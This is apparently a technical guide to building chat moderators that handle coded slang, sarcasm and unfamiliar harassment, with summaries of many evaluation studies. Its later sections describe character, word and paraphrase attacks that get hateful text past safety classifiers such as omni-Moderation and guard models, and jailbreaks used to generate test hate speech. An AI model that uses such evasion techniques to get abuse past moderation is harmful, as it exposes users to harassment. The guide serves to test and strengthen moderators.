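Mehta and Giunchiglia also found a 23% higher false positive rate for expressions common among young people from minorities. They don't give the two rates, so the difference could be modest (12.3% against 10%) or large (49% against 40%). Either way, a builder who adds slang to a moderator should check whose ordinary conversation it then flags.

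### Cybercrime slang with more and less context

Okatsu and colleagues tested how much extra information helps. One of them searched Discord servers connected with cybercrime and picked 100 messages that looked hard to understand. Three graduate students and two of OpenAI's open models then wrote explanations of each message. Other students compared these explanations with reference answers and counted the matches.

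| Who explained the messages | Message only | With 20 messages before and 20 after | With full history and outside sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, on average | 2.7 | 5.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33 | 41 | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37 | 58 | Not tested |

The larger model gained 21 matches from the surrounding chat, but the students gained almost none. This is probably because the model had already learned much of the slang and used the chat to choose between meanings, whereas the students, who worked in Japanese, had no meanings to choose from. A model would be in the students' position with a code that five friends invented last week. A live moderator also wouldn't have the 20 later messages.

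The students' last result shows how much outside knowledge can help. They could read the channel's whole history, search the web and consult an LLM. The figure of 62.7 somewhat overstates their performance, because the same three students then settled the reference answers together, which a security expert reviewed. The researchers didn't give the models these sources, so the study doesn't show how much they would help a model.

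The students were also almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 78.5 when their explanation matched the reference answer and 75.8 when it was wrong. A platform that asks reviewers how sure they are about a code shouldn't rely on those ratings to find their mistakes.

### Codes that people explain in public

Some groups want newcomers to learn their codes. In VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe describe comments they collected by hand under a Daily Mail TikTok video of Elon Musk speaking at President Trump's inauguration. The video had 131,000 comments within days. Some commenters used emojis, numbers and symbols to refer to neo-Nazi ideas or to insult ethnic groups. Others explained how to use these codes correctly.

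The researchers chose a single, extremely popular video and don't report how many coded comments TikTok removed, so the study can't show how well the codes evaded moderation. It does suggest where a platform could look for new codes. If commenters teach each other a code in public, software can search for questions such as "what does 7 mean?" and pass the replies to the people who maintain the platform's list.

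The same comments show why such a list needs more than one meaning per word. Some users praised Musk as "sigma", meaning successful and popular, but Mehta and Giunchiglia list it as a term that has picked up a discriminatory use in some communities.

### Glossaries and definitions in the prompt

A glossary of codes works badly as a list of banned words. Blocking every message that contains "7" would also block messages about scores, times and ages. The moderator has to decide which meaning the writer intended, a task that linguists call word-sense disambiguation. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to do this for dog whistles with LLMs, and used it to collect 16,550 examples in which the writer very probably meant the coded sense.

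A prompt in *From Utterances to Networks* (2026), a study of how slang spreads on Reddit, could be adapted for moderation. It gives an LLM a community's glossary, some context and one message, and the LLM lists the glossary terms that the message uses as slang rather than literally. A moderator would then have to judge whether the message breaks a rule, since most slang is harmless.

Sending the whole glossary with every message would be expensive. At 40 tokens per entry, a thousand entries would take 40,000 tokens, while the policy and message in the earlier examples took 508 together. The software can instead look up the words in the message and add only the matching entries. Two entries would bring the total to 588 tokens. The lookup should come after the spelling repairs, so that "sevn" still matches the entry for "seven". It should also depend on the server where the message was posted,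 because "7" has no special meaning on other servers.

Each entry should give the innocent meaning as well as the hostile one, with an example of both. A definition that mentions only the insult may lead the model to flag innocent uses. To check, a builder can run a few hundred innocent uses of "7" through the moderator with and without the entry and compare the false positive rates. Examples may be as valuable as the definition. De Kock and colleagues supplied ten posts with each Incels term, which probably accounts for some of the large improvement they found.

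A glossary entry starts to go out of date as soon as it is written. A group may drop "7" when outsiders learn what it means, and after that the entry can only cause false alarms. Each entry should carry the date when a reviewer last saw the hostile use, and the platform should retire the entry if several months pass without another sighting. Definitions that the software adds to the prompt are only as current as the glossary, but a correction takes effect with the next message. Look-alike tables and sound codes need far less attention, because the shapes and sounds of letters hardly change.

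### Retraining

Retraining puts new codes into the model itself. It adds no processing to each message, and it is the main option for an encoder classifier, which can't follow a written definition. But developers have to find and label enough examples first, and the new model starts to go out of date as soon as they stop collecting them. Removing a code that people no longer use may require retraining again.

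A model can also learn particular disguises without learning how disguises work. Ma and colleagues further trained a spelling corrector on Chinese hate speech. On the artificial sound-alikes, its F1 for detecting disguised words in whole sentences was 35.8%, compared with 62.7% for an ordinary BERT that had no such training but used their word list and sound matching. The researchers think the trained corrector had memorised fixed substitutions.

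The glossary suits codes that change quickly, and the encoder can then be retrained less often. The coded messages that the LLM finds with the glossary can be used to train the encoder once people have checked them.

### Asking the people who see the abuse

Players who receive coded insults may understand them months before anyone writes a glossary entry. A report form can include a field for what a word means on that server, which Dana can fill in within a few seconds. One report shouldn't be enough to create an entry, because Bo could then report "7" as an insult and get Dana's friends flagged for posting the score. The platform can wait for reports from several unconnected players, or look for messages that fit the reported meaning.

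This information is up to date when it arrives, but it depends on people continuing to report. Kaushik and Hasan suspect that many Roblox players have already given up on reporting because they see abusers keep sending messages after the filter catches them. In Mehta and Giunchiglia's study, 76% of the young participants were reluctant to discuss worrying online interactions with their parents. Telling players what happened after they reported someone might encourage them to keep reporting.

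## Judging sarcasm and mock praise

When Bo writes "great job dana, we're so lucky to have you", the moderator has to infer that Bo means the opposite. A glossary won't help, because every word is spelled correctly and has its ordinary meaning. Glossaries are useful for coded words such as "7", which a moderator can look up once somebody has explained that it means "flumper".

A model that takes the words literally will mistake mock praise for a compliment. *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026), a study of how models interpret slang, includes a remark mocking a gamer, whose writer marvelled that "rodent intelligence" had progressed as far as "mad gaming skills". BERT-large, an encoder, connected the remark with actual animals. GPT-4o handled sarcasm better overall but still misread subtle cases.

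A moderator that treats sarcasm itself as a sign of abuse will flag many harmless jokes, because people also use sarcasm to tease their friends, mock politicians and complain about the weather.

### Restating the message before judging it

Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026), in *SarcasTraps*, a study of sarcastic hate speech in Turkish, gave their annotators a two-step procedure that a moderator can copy:

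1. Work out what the writer means, and put it in plain words.
2. Decide whether that plain claim is hateful.

In one clear case, under a title about Syrians "invading" a beach, the writer called them brothers who were tired from the war and deserved to enjoy the sea. Given that title, the exaggerated sympathy suggests the writer means something like "these people have no business enjoying themselves here". That is hostile to Syrians as a group, and the annotators labelled the entry hateful.

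Someone responded to a title asking whether Freemasons or Jews rule the world by saying that minibus and taxi drivers do, meaning roughly that drivers act as if they were in charge. The title repeats an antisemitic conspiracy theory, but the answer doesn't attack Jews, and the annotators labelled it sarcastic and harmless.

Readers might disagree about the invented remark "nobody throws a quiet wedding like the Velnians". One might restate it as "Velnian weddings are loud and fun", and another as "Velnians are inconsiderate neighbours". Each restatement is easy to judge, so they disagree only about what the writer meant. It would help to know whether the writer is Velnian, or whether the thread began with a complaint about noise.

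For harassment, the moderator can still restate the message plainly and ask whether the plain claim breaks the harassment rule. Sarcasm shouldn't excuse a message or make the penalty worse. If Bo writes "great job dana" after Dana loses a match, he means "you played badly". Most games would allow the plain sentence, so they should allow the sarcastic one too. If he tells her for the tenth time this week how lucky the team is to have her, he probably means "we want you gone", and the repetition makes it harassment.

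### People disagree about sarcasm too

Three native Turkish speakers labelled the SarcasTraps entries independently. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance as kappa does, was 0.755 for hate and 0.659 for sarcasm. After discussing their differences, they agreed on all but five entries.

*Yor-Sarc* (2026), a collection of 436 texts in Yoruba, shows how much judgements of sarcasm can depend on the reader. The strictest of its three annotators called 31% of the texts sarcastic, and the least strict 46%. When the researchers questioned them afterwards, all three had recognised the same cues but had required different amounts of evidence. If a platform sends each doubtful message to only one reviewer, some decisions will therefore depend on which reviewer receives it.

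In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages describe what Reddit comments implied. They found that many apparent disagreements reflected different defensible readings of the same comment. A test set that keeps only the majority label treats these comments as if they had one right answer.

### How sarcasm affected hate speech detectors

The 479 entries in SarcasTraps come from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish site where users write short entries under shared titles. Metin and Keküllüoğlu looked for titles about Greeks, Jews or Israelis, and immigrants or refugees. The annotators labelled each entry for both hate and sarcasm:

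| | Plain | Sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 154 | 94 |
| Harmless | 124 | 107 |

These labels make it possible to measure how often a detector misses sarcastic hate and, separately, how often it flags harmless sarcasm.

The researchers trained two encoders, BERTurk and XLM-RoBERTa, on each of two older collections of Turkish hate speech. This gave them four classifiers, and they averaged each one's results over five training runs. They also gave GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 a definition of hate speech and asked whether each entry met it. All the systems received the title as well as the entry.

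The encoders missed most of the sarcastic hate. Their recall was 0.66 to 0.82 on plain entries, but only 0.29 to 0.40 on sarcastic ones. GPT-4.1's recall fell much less, from 0.99 to 0.82, but its precision dropped from 0.83 to 0.57.

GPT-4.1 flagged 77 of the 94 hateful sarcastic entries, or 82%. Those 77 made up 57% of its flags on sarcastic entries, so it must have flagged about 136 in total, including about 59 harmless ones. That is 55% of the 107 harmless sarcastic entries. The same calculation for plain entries gives about 32 wrong flags on 124 harmless entries, or 26%. The table shows the results for all the systems, with false positive rates calculated this way.

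| System | Plain hate found | Harmless plain entries flagged | Sarcastic hate found | Harmless sarcasm flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 26% | 82% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 | 98% | 42% | 76% | 60% |
| Four encoders | 66–82% | 10–20% | 29–40% | 9–27% |

GPT-4.1 caught far more sarcastic hate than the encoders, but much of its advantage came from flagging more sarcasm of every kind. It flagged hateful sarcasm 27 percentage points more often than harmless sarcasm, compared with 23 points for the best encoder. On plain entries, the gap was 73 points for GPT-4.1 and 64 for the same encoder. Sarcasm therefore made both much worse at telling hateful entries from harmless ones, though the encoder's errors were mostly misses and GPT-4.1's were mostly false alarms.

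F1 hides this problem. A moderator that flagged all 201 sarcastic entries without reading them would score 0.64. GPT-4.1 scored 0.67, and Llama 0.62.

All four encoders missed the same 41 hateful sarcastic entries. The misses often involved mock praise or hints at violence. The two LLMs tended to flag sarcastic political comments and criticism, and both flagged the same 46 harmless entries. Requiring both LLMs to agree before acting would therefore still have left 46 of GPT-4.1's 59 wrong flags.

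The prompt may explain some of the LLMs' errors. It contained no mention of sarcasm, and the LLMs didn't have to restate the entry, as the annotators did. They had to commit to a label before explaining it. When unsure, they had to choose the more likely label and mention the doubt in their explanation. The scores counted only the labels, so a doubtful verdict counted the same as a confident one.

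### How far these results carry over

SarcasTraps has only 107 harmless sarcastic entries, so GPT-4.1's false positive rate on similar entries in general could plausibly be between 46% and 64%. Even the low end of that range is well above its 26% rate on plain entries.

The researchers also chose titles where they expected hostility, and nearly half of the sarcastic entries were hateful. Hateful sarcasm is probably much rarer in ordinary chat, so a larger share of the flags there would be wrong.

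The test covers hatred of groups, and the researchers excluded entries that attacked only an individual, so it doesn't measure how well the systems recognise mock praise aimed at Dana. That could be harder, because "great job dana" doesn't mention a nationality or religion that might lead a model to flag it.

Other languages may signal sarcasm in ways that a Turkish test can't cover. *The Register Gap* (2026), a paper on Nigerian public debate, points out that switching from Standard English to Pidgin can itself mark a remark as sarcastic. A moderator that translates everything into Standard English before judging it would lose that clue.

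GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 are also old models, and nobody appears to have published SarcasTraps results for newer ones. AIMultiple, a technology research firm, tested newer models on irony, and all scored at least 82%. GPT 5.5 scored 91% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 86%. AIMultiple concludes that any of them is a safe starting point for work that depends on catching sarcasm.

That conclusion goes too far for moderation, because recognising irony doesn't establish whether the intended claim is hostile. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87% on a test of irony but only 65% on a separate test of hatefulness. A model could also do well on both tests and still misjudge messages that are ironic and hateful at once.

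Scores on sarcasm also depend on whether a person or a model wrote the test sentences. Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026), in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?*, found that models were almost perfect on machine-written sarcasm but did no better than guessing on sarcasm from real people. They conclude that the models had learned to recognise statistical traces of generated text. A moderator tested on sarcastic insults written by an LLM may therefore score much higher than it would on messages from real users.

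### Mockery under YouTube videos

The closest evidence on personal harassment is *Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025), which compared three LLMs on 5,080 comments from four YouTube videos that had attracted a lot of abuse. Two people labelled 1,334 of the comments harmful. The models received the same short prompt and one comment at a time. The prompt told them to understand the context, but they weren't given any.

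Muminovic and a second reviewer then read 200 of the disagreements to find out what had gone wrong. Each model had somewhat different weaknesses:

| Model | Recall | Precision | Mockery it missed | Harmless comments it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 89% | Hostility presented as humour, such as pleasure at seeing someone in hospital | Emotional comments about mental health and recovery |
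| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88% | 77% | Sarcastic public shaming and calls for people to unsubscribe | Worry about the creator, such as "please take care of yourself" |
| Claude 3 Opus | 72% | 92% | False concern, and insults made by allusion | Sarcastic jokes, friendly roasts and exaggeration |

All three also missed some mock praise, ridicule using clown emojis, and suggestions that viewers ignore a creator until his career collapsed. Claude missed a comment that proposed sending the creator back to Arkham, the asylum in the Batman stories. Anybody who knows the stories will understand that the writer is calling him insane, even though nothing in the comment is openly rude.

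Concern is particularly hard to judge. A worried fan and a bully pretending to be worried can both write "please take care of yourself". A moderator given only that sentence must either flag the fan's message or let the bully's through.

The overall scores don't measure how well the models detect sarcasm, because nobody labelled which comments were sarcastic. GPT-4.1's recall of 84% may come mostly from open insults. The models are also old, so their individual weaknesses are more useful for deciding what to test than for choosing which company's model to buy.

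Requiring all three models to agree before flagging a comment would have prevented nearly all the false alarms, since all three wrongly flagged only 12 of the 3,746 harmless comments. But this rule would have caught at most 72% of the harmful comments, the share Claude caught, and would still have missed the mockery that all three failed to flag.

### Training on sarcasm first

A builder could try training an encoder on sarcasm before training it on hate speech. Cabrera, Lei and Ortega (2025) did this with a BERT-based model in *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness*. They trained it first on 104,161 Reddit comments labelled for sarcasm, then on the 21,480 tweets of the Implicit Hate Corpus, and finally on part of ETHOS, a set of 998 comments labelled for hate.

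On the rest of ETHOS, recall rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and precision from 0.73 to 0.77. The paper credits the sarcasm training, but the sample sizes it lists suggest that the sarcasm-trained model had also trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus, while the comparison model had trained only on ETHOS. The extra examples of hate could account for much of the gain.

The comparison on the Implicit Hate Corpus itself is more informative. When the test included both open and implicit hate, sarcasm training raised precision from 0.63 to 0.67 and left recall at 0.73. When the only hateful tweets in the test were implicit, precision rose from 0.50 to 0.59, but recall fell from 0.73 to 0.66. The model flagged fewer tweets and missed more of the indirect hate that the training was supposed to help it find. For this second test, the paper reports an F1 of 0.596 both with and without sarcasm training, but the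 precision and recall it prints for the sarcasm-trained model give 0.625.

Sarcasm training therefore seems to do little to help models catch the mockery they miss, though it may reduce false alarms. If labels show only whether a comment is sarcastic, a model can't learn from them whether the intended claim is hostile. Cabrera and colleagues also found that their model relied heavily on charged language. In one case, it labelled as hate speech an angry comment by someone proud of being gay.

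### Asking an LLM to restate the message

An LLM can follow the annotators' two steps without any training. In *Pragmatic Inference Chain (PIC) Improving LLMs’ Reasoning of Authentic Implicit Toxic Language*, Chen and Wang (2025) tested a similar procedure on 3,097 Chinese comments about gender, each shown with the post it answered. They prompted the model to explain any metaphors or special terms, state the comment's meaning in everyday language, look for anything that conflicted with gender equality, and only then choose a label.

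GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 64% to 76%, and three other models gained 14 to 20 percentage points. QwQ-32B, which is designed for step-by-step reasoning, barely changed. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did worse when given generic instructions to think step by step and worked examples from another task. Extra reasoning had similarly hurt models on Chinese sound-alikes, so the effect seems to depend on what the model reasons about.

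These gains are less impressive than they look. About 69% of the comments were non-toxic, so a program that always chose "non-toxic" would have beaten every model's original score. Even with the new prompt, only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 beat that program. The researchers also developed the steps using 400 toxic comments that were part of the final test. The prompt is easy to try, but a builder should measure recall and the false positive rate separately, on messages that were not used to develop it.

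All five models failed on about 7.5% of the comments. Many of these came from writers who adopted someone else's point of view, such as men who wrote as women to mock them. In a game, Bo might type "hi i'm dana and i lose every match on purpose". The model has to detect that Bo is imitating Dana before it can restate what he means.

Another approach is to have one model argue that a post is hateful, another argue that it's innocent, and a third decide. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, tested this on posts that combined text and an image. Some posts contained text or an image that looked hateful alone but was harmless in combination with the other. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 49% of these posts with an ordinary prompt, but only 13% when it acted as the judge and was given both arguments. The method also raised its recall across the whole test from 68% to 86%.

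Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate on the same kind of post fell less, from 39% to 26%, and its overall recall dropped from 93% to 86%. These results may not carry over to chat, because AI models wrote many of the captions and the posts weren't text-only sarcasm. Still, GPT-5's result with the ordinary prompt suggests that newer models can also flag content that only looks hateful.

The debate needs several model calls, which makes it too slow for every line of live chat. With Qwen3-VL-Plus in all the roles, giving every post the full debate also lowered accuracy in sorting posts by type of hate to 74%, from 80% when openly hateful posts got a shorter review. A platform could reserve the debate for messages with two plausible meanings.

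### When to flag and when to ask a person

A moderator should have three possible answers: breaks the rule, doesn't break it, and unclear. It can act alone on a sarcastic message if the claim, restated without the sarcasm, breaks the rule and it can point to evidence that the writer meant it that way. For example, it could act on Bo's message "please stay forever, we love losing" if Bo had just spent ten minutes telling Dana to quit.

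A message is unclear if it has two plausible meanings and only one breaks the rule. The platform can usually leave such a message up while a person checks it, because one piece of doubtful praise does limited harm. A possible threat needs a much faster check. If nobody has reported the message and it seems to be the first of its kind, the platform may reasonably only keep a record.

The reviewer should know the language and the community, and should see the same context as the model. The reviewer should also restate the message before seeing the model's restatement, which might influence the answer. If two reviewers restate the message differently, a third vote will produce a decision without making the message clearer. A platform that wants to avoid false accusations could then decline to punish the sender and watch for a repeat.

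Dana can report how she took the message, which matters under a harassment rule even if Bo insists he was joking. But her report doesn't prove what he meant, so a reviewer should still look at what happened before the message.

### What to record

A label of "toxic, 0.71" is little use to someone who reviews the case a week later. For a sarcastic message, the platform could keep a record like this:

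| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Message | "so lucky to have you, dana" |
| Context supplied | The ten previous lines, and a note that Dana's team had just lost |
| Intended claim | Dana is a bad player and should leave |
| Target | Dana |
| Evidence | Bo had told her to quit twice in five minutes |
| Other plausible reading | Bo was trying to cheer her up |
| Sarcastic? | Yes |
| Decision | Breaks the harassment rule; a reviewer agreed |

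Schouten and colleagues also separate what a comment claims from the writer's attitude to the claim. This distinction helps with quotations. If Dana writes "bo thinks i should quit, how charming", she is repeating Bo's claim to object to it. A moderator that records only the claim might flag Dana, even though she is the victim.

It also helps to record the type of mockery, because a moderator may handle one type well and another badly. *ToxiFrench* (2025), a study of toxic comments in French, provides useful categories, including humour used to convey hatred, hostility presented as kindness or concern, and mocking repetition of someone else's words. It also has a category for quoting abuse without endorsing it, which a moderator should normally allow.

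The field for sarcasm should never count as evidence against the sender. In SarcasTraps, sarcastic entries were slightly less likely to be hateful than plain ones, at 47% against 55%. The field lets the builder measure errors on sarcastic and plain messages separately. To do that, people also need to label a random sample of the messages the moderator passed, because records of flagged messages don't include the mock praise it missed.

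## Testing whether a classifier recognises unfamiliar harassment

A moderator may do well on every message a platform has collected and still miss harassment unlike any of them. Developers usually train a classifier on most of a set of labelled messages and test it on the rest. The test messages then come from the same site and months as the training messages, and often from the same people. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) mentions an extreme case, a collection of tweets in which 70% of the sexist ones and 90% of the racist ones came from a single author. A classifier could score well on that collection by learning one person's favourite phrases.

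Prompted LLMs have a similar problem. The platform doesn't train the model on its own messages, but the model's developer may have trained it on the public datasets that researchers use as tests. A builder who keeps rewording the prompt until it works on the test messages also fits the prompt to those messages, so good results on them may not carry over to unfamiliar harassment.

A classifier's score can fall sharply on datasets it wasn't trained on. In *HatePrototypes*, Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025) trained BERT on HateXplain, a collection of hateful and ordinary posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Its macro-F1 was 0.78 on other posts from HateXplain, 0.58 on the Implicit Hate Corpus, 0.47 on OLID and 0.43 on SBIC, a collection of posts that imply stereotypes. BERT labelled 44% of the SBIC posts correctly, fewer than the roughly 68% it would have got right by labelling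 every post hateful.

These datasets differ in where the posts came from, how open the hostility is and what the labellers counted as hateful, so the drop could have several causes. To fix it, a builder needs tests that separate these causes.

### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

| What is new | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The source of the text | The rules and the kind of abuse | A classifier trained on forum comments has to judge game chat |
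| The wording | The meaning and the rules | "nobody wants dana on this team" becomes "this team would be happier without dana" |
| Implicit hostility | The target and the writer's aim | "dana is useless" becomes "maybe dana should try a game with fewer buttons" |
| The rulebook | The message | A server that used to allow insults between friends bans them |

All four can be static tests, which use a fixed set of messages. The builder should fix the model, prompt and threshold before anyone looks at the results, then run the moderator on a familiar set and an unfamiliar one and compare recall and false positive rates. Both sets need harmless messages that resemble the harmful ones. Otherwise a moderator could seem to recognise unfamiliar abuse when it is only flagging more messages of every kind.

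### Text from a new source

A builder can test a classifier on an unfamiliar source by leaving a whole server, platform or period out of the training data and using it as the test set. No author should appear in both sets, and the same labellers should apply the same rules to each.

Writing the test messages with an LLM is quicker, but it can give misleading results. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) reran a 2025 study of how well hate speech detectors work on LLM-written text. The eight detectors tested on both LLM-written and human-written text had F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.84 on the original LLM-written set, but only 0.47 to 0.66 on the human-written set. The score for OpenAI's newer moderation model, omni-Moderation, fell from 0.84 to 0.52.

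F1 depends partly on how common hate is in each set, so the difference doesn't only reflect how hard the text is to classify. But the machine-written hate was probably easier to spot, because it came from prompts asking a model to say something toxic, harmful or negative about a named group. Users who want to keep their accounts have good reason to write less plainly.

Becker and colleagues also generated a new set with nine LLMs, three of which the original study hadn't used. They asked each model about 34 groups, both directly and with two jailbreaks. After they removed refusals, 10,953 texts remained, of which 5,054 were hateful. Two of the three added models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, produced no hateful text, and neither did GPT-4. The set therefore shows little about how detectors would handle hate written by the newest models.

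On this new set, omni-Moderation had the best F1, at 0.89. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, supplied nearly all the labels, and the researchers suspect that this helped omni-Moderation. They labelled 900 of the texts themselves and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 788. An LLM can save a great deal of labelling, but it shouldn't come from the same company as the moderator being tested.

### Altered text and lost meaning

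Becker and colleagues then used automated attacks to alter hateful texts until a detector passed them. They started with 120 texts that the original study had selected because three detectors flagged them. Even the weakest attack on omni-Moderation, which changed individual characters, had a success rate of 0.711. This rate matches 81 successes in 114 attempts, so the calculation probably leaves out six texts that the model passed before any change.

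The original study had selected some of these texts with an unusually low threshold, so the sample included borderline cases whose classification was easy to change. When Becker and colleagues drew a new random sample, the rate for the same attack was 0.667.

These tests were partly adaptive, because the character attack queried the detector about 100 times per text and used the scores to choose its next change. In a separate experiment, the researchers altered words until a copy of omni-Moderation passed the text, then sent the result to the real model once. The real model passed between 21% and 40% of these texts, depending on the copy and the sample. The same kind of word replacement succeeded 92% to 99% of the time when it could query the real model repeatedly. A fixed set of altered messages may therefore make a moderator look much safer than it is against someone who keeps trying.

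Automatic scoring can also count an attack as successful when the attack has removed the abuse from the text. Suppose a program changes "Velnians ruin every town" to "melons ruin every town", and the detector passes it. The detector is right, because the new sentence doesn't attack anyone, but it is scored as a miss.

To check for this, Becker and colleagues read ten successful results from each attack. The last column below multiplies the success rate by the share of those ten that were still equally hateful towards the same group.

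| What the attack on omni-Moderation changed | Success rate | Still equally hateful, of 10 | Success rate with meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 71% | 8 | 57% |
| Words and characters | 77% | 8 | 62% |
| Words | 99% | 7 | 69% |
| Words, except those naming a group | 82% | 10 | 82% |
| The whole text, by paraphrasing | 92% | 7 | 64% |

The attack that left group names unchanged succeeded more often than ordinary word replacement when only texts that kept their meaning were counted as successes. When texts that lost their meaning were also counted, it succeeded less often (82% against 99%), partly because ordinary word replacement sometimes succeeded by changing whom the text was about.

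Ten readings per attack are too few for precise corrections. With eight out of ten, the true share could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%, so the corrected rate for character changes could be between 35% and 67%, and even 35% would be a serious weakness.

The table counts the spoiled texts as failed attacks. Dropping them from the test instead would raise the corrected figure for character changes from 57% to 66%, because the total would shrink too. A report should state which method it uses.

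Paraphrasing lost the most meaning when the target was Perspective. It succeeded on 85% of texts, but only three of the ten that the researchers read were as hateful as the originals, so the adjusted success rate is about 25%. In a harassment test, people should read each altered message to confirm that it still insults Dana and that a player could understand it at a glance.

### New wording for the same meaning

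A moderator should give the same verdict on two sentences that mean the same thing. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested this on six guard models from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. The study reworded chatbot answers rather than user messages, so its results show a weakness in guard models but don't measure how often reworded harassment gets through.

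A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote answers to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of text about minority groups. It then paraphrased each answer and judged which paraphrases kept the meaning. Each guard model gave every version a safety score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold between safe and unsafe. An answer counted as a "label flip" if at least one paraphrase received a different label from the original.

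Rewording flipped the labels of 36% to 75% of the answers that a guard model had confidently labelled unsafe (scores of 0.25 or below), depending on the model, but fewer than 1% of those it had confidently labelled safe. The first figure is the relevant one for evasion, which succeeds when an unsafe message is reworded and then labelled safe.

The flip rate counts an answer as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases changes the verdict, so it can be much higher than the chance that a single rewording works. If each paraphrase independently had a 5% chance of changing the verdict, an answer with ten paraphrases would have about a 40% chance of at least one flip. A builder should report both the share of rewordings that pass and the share of messages for which at least one rewording passes.

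Some of the flips may also have been correct. When Qwen accepted two sentences as equivalent on a standard test of sentence similarity, people had rated them as very similar only 64% of the time. Stricter settings raised this to 92% but made Qwen reject nearly all the true paraphrases. In one of the paper's examples, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The first sentence could be about immigrants, while the second sounds like IT security advice.

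#### Training a model to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos propose a remedy that needs no human labels. For each group of paraphrases, the guard model produces scores p₁ to pₙ. The software chooses one target score, p̂, for the whole group and trains the model to reduce the average distance from it:

L = (1/n) × (|p₁ − p̂| + … + |pₙ − p̂|)

Using the mean or the median as the target made the models more consistent but less accurate, and the mean tended to push scores towards "safe". The researchers therefore developed a more cautious rule, which converts the scores to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and measures their skew. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few look much less safe, it is the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, it is the 40th.

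Suppose five wordings of an insult get safety scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90, and the model wrongly labels the last two safe. This rule sets the target at 0.12 rather than at the mean of 0.37, so training lowers the last two scores towards the other three.

The rule can also make the model less accurate, because the method doesn't identify which verdicts are correct. If the model wrongly classifies most wordings of an insult as safe and recognises only one or two, the target moves towards "safe", and training may remove the correct verdicts.

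Average flip rates fell by between 45% and 81%. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a separate test of chatbot answers, rose by about one to three percentage points for five models and fell slightly for the sixth. The smaller ShieldGemma model became the most consistent, with an average flip rate of 6.5%, but its accuracy on BeaverTails was only 49%.

The researchers then tried four styles they hadn't used in training, including legal language and pirate talk. After training, confidently unsafe answers flipped less often in all six models, but confidently safe answers flipped more often in three of them. In the larger Granite Guardian model, the flip rate for confidently safe answers rose from 19% to 27%. Someone using this method should check whether the moderator starts flagging harmless jokes written in odd styles.

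A test for user messages could start with 100 insults that the moderator catches. Writers would reword each one five ways, and two readers who hadn't seen the moderator's verdicts would discard any rewordings that had lost the original meaning. Harmless messages need the same treatment, so that the test also reveals harmless rewordings that the moderator flags.

### Implicit hostility

To test for implicit hostility, the builder needs pairs of messages with the same target and aim, one openly hostile and one indirect. The Turkish sarcasm results suggest that the difference in detection can be large, since encoders that found most of the plain hate found only 29% to 40% of the sarcastic hate.

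Proskurina and colleagues tested two guard models on four existing datasets. They also tried a remedy based on "prototypes". A language model represents each text internally as a long list of numbers. The software averages these lists over labelled hateful examples to make one prototype, and over harmless examples to make another:

μ_c = (1/N_c) × (h(x₁) + … + h(x_{N_c}))

Here h(x) is the model's representation of text x, and N_c is the number of examples in class c. A new message gets the label of whichever prototype it resembles more. The guard model needs no retraining. The table gives macro-F1 before and after adding the prototypes.

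| Dataset | Kind of hostility | Llama Guard 3 1B | With prototypes | BLOOMZ guard 3B | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID | Explicit | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| HateXplain | Explicit | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Implicit | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| SBIC | Implicit | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

As expected, the BLOOMZ model scored lower on both implicit datasets. Its accuracy on the Implicit Hate Corpus was 65.6%, almost exactly what it would have scored by never flagging anything.

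Llama Guard fits less well, because its lowest score was on OLID, where the abuse is explicit. About 31% of OLID's tweets are offensive, so Llama Guard's 47% accuracy means that at least a fifth of all the tweets were harmless but wrongly flagged. Subtle language can't explain those errors. The datasets also differ in their source and their definition of hate, so matched pairs would be a better test.

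Prototypes raised macro-F1 in all eight comparisons, although the BLOOMZ model's accuracy fell on two datasets. In experiments with other models, prototypes built from 50 examples of each class worked nearly as well as those built from 500. But the prototypes used labelled examples from the same dataset as the test, so these results show how quickly a guard model can adapt to a new kind of hostility, not whether it would recognise that hostility without such examples.

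The researchers also compared kinds of implicit hate, using BERT and a similar-sized model called OPT. Incitement was the hardest to classify, and models trained on other datasets got only 40% to 58% of it right. Some of the examples they missed presented a call to action as something positive. The ironic examples they missed were often a joke question followed by its answer. A test set should therefore include messages like "the whole server is counting on you to make dana feel unwelcome" and "what do you call a team with dana on it? last."

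### When a name or a group decides the verdict

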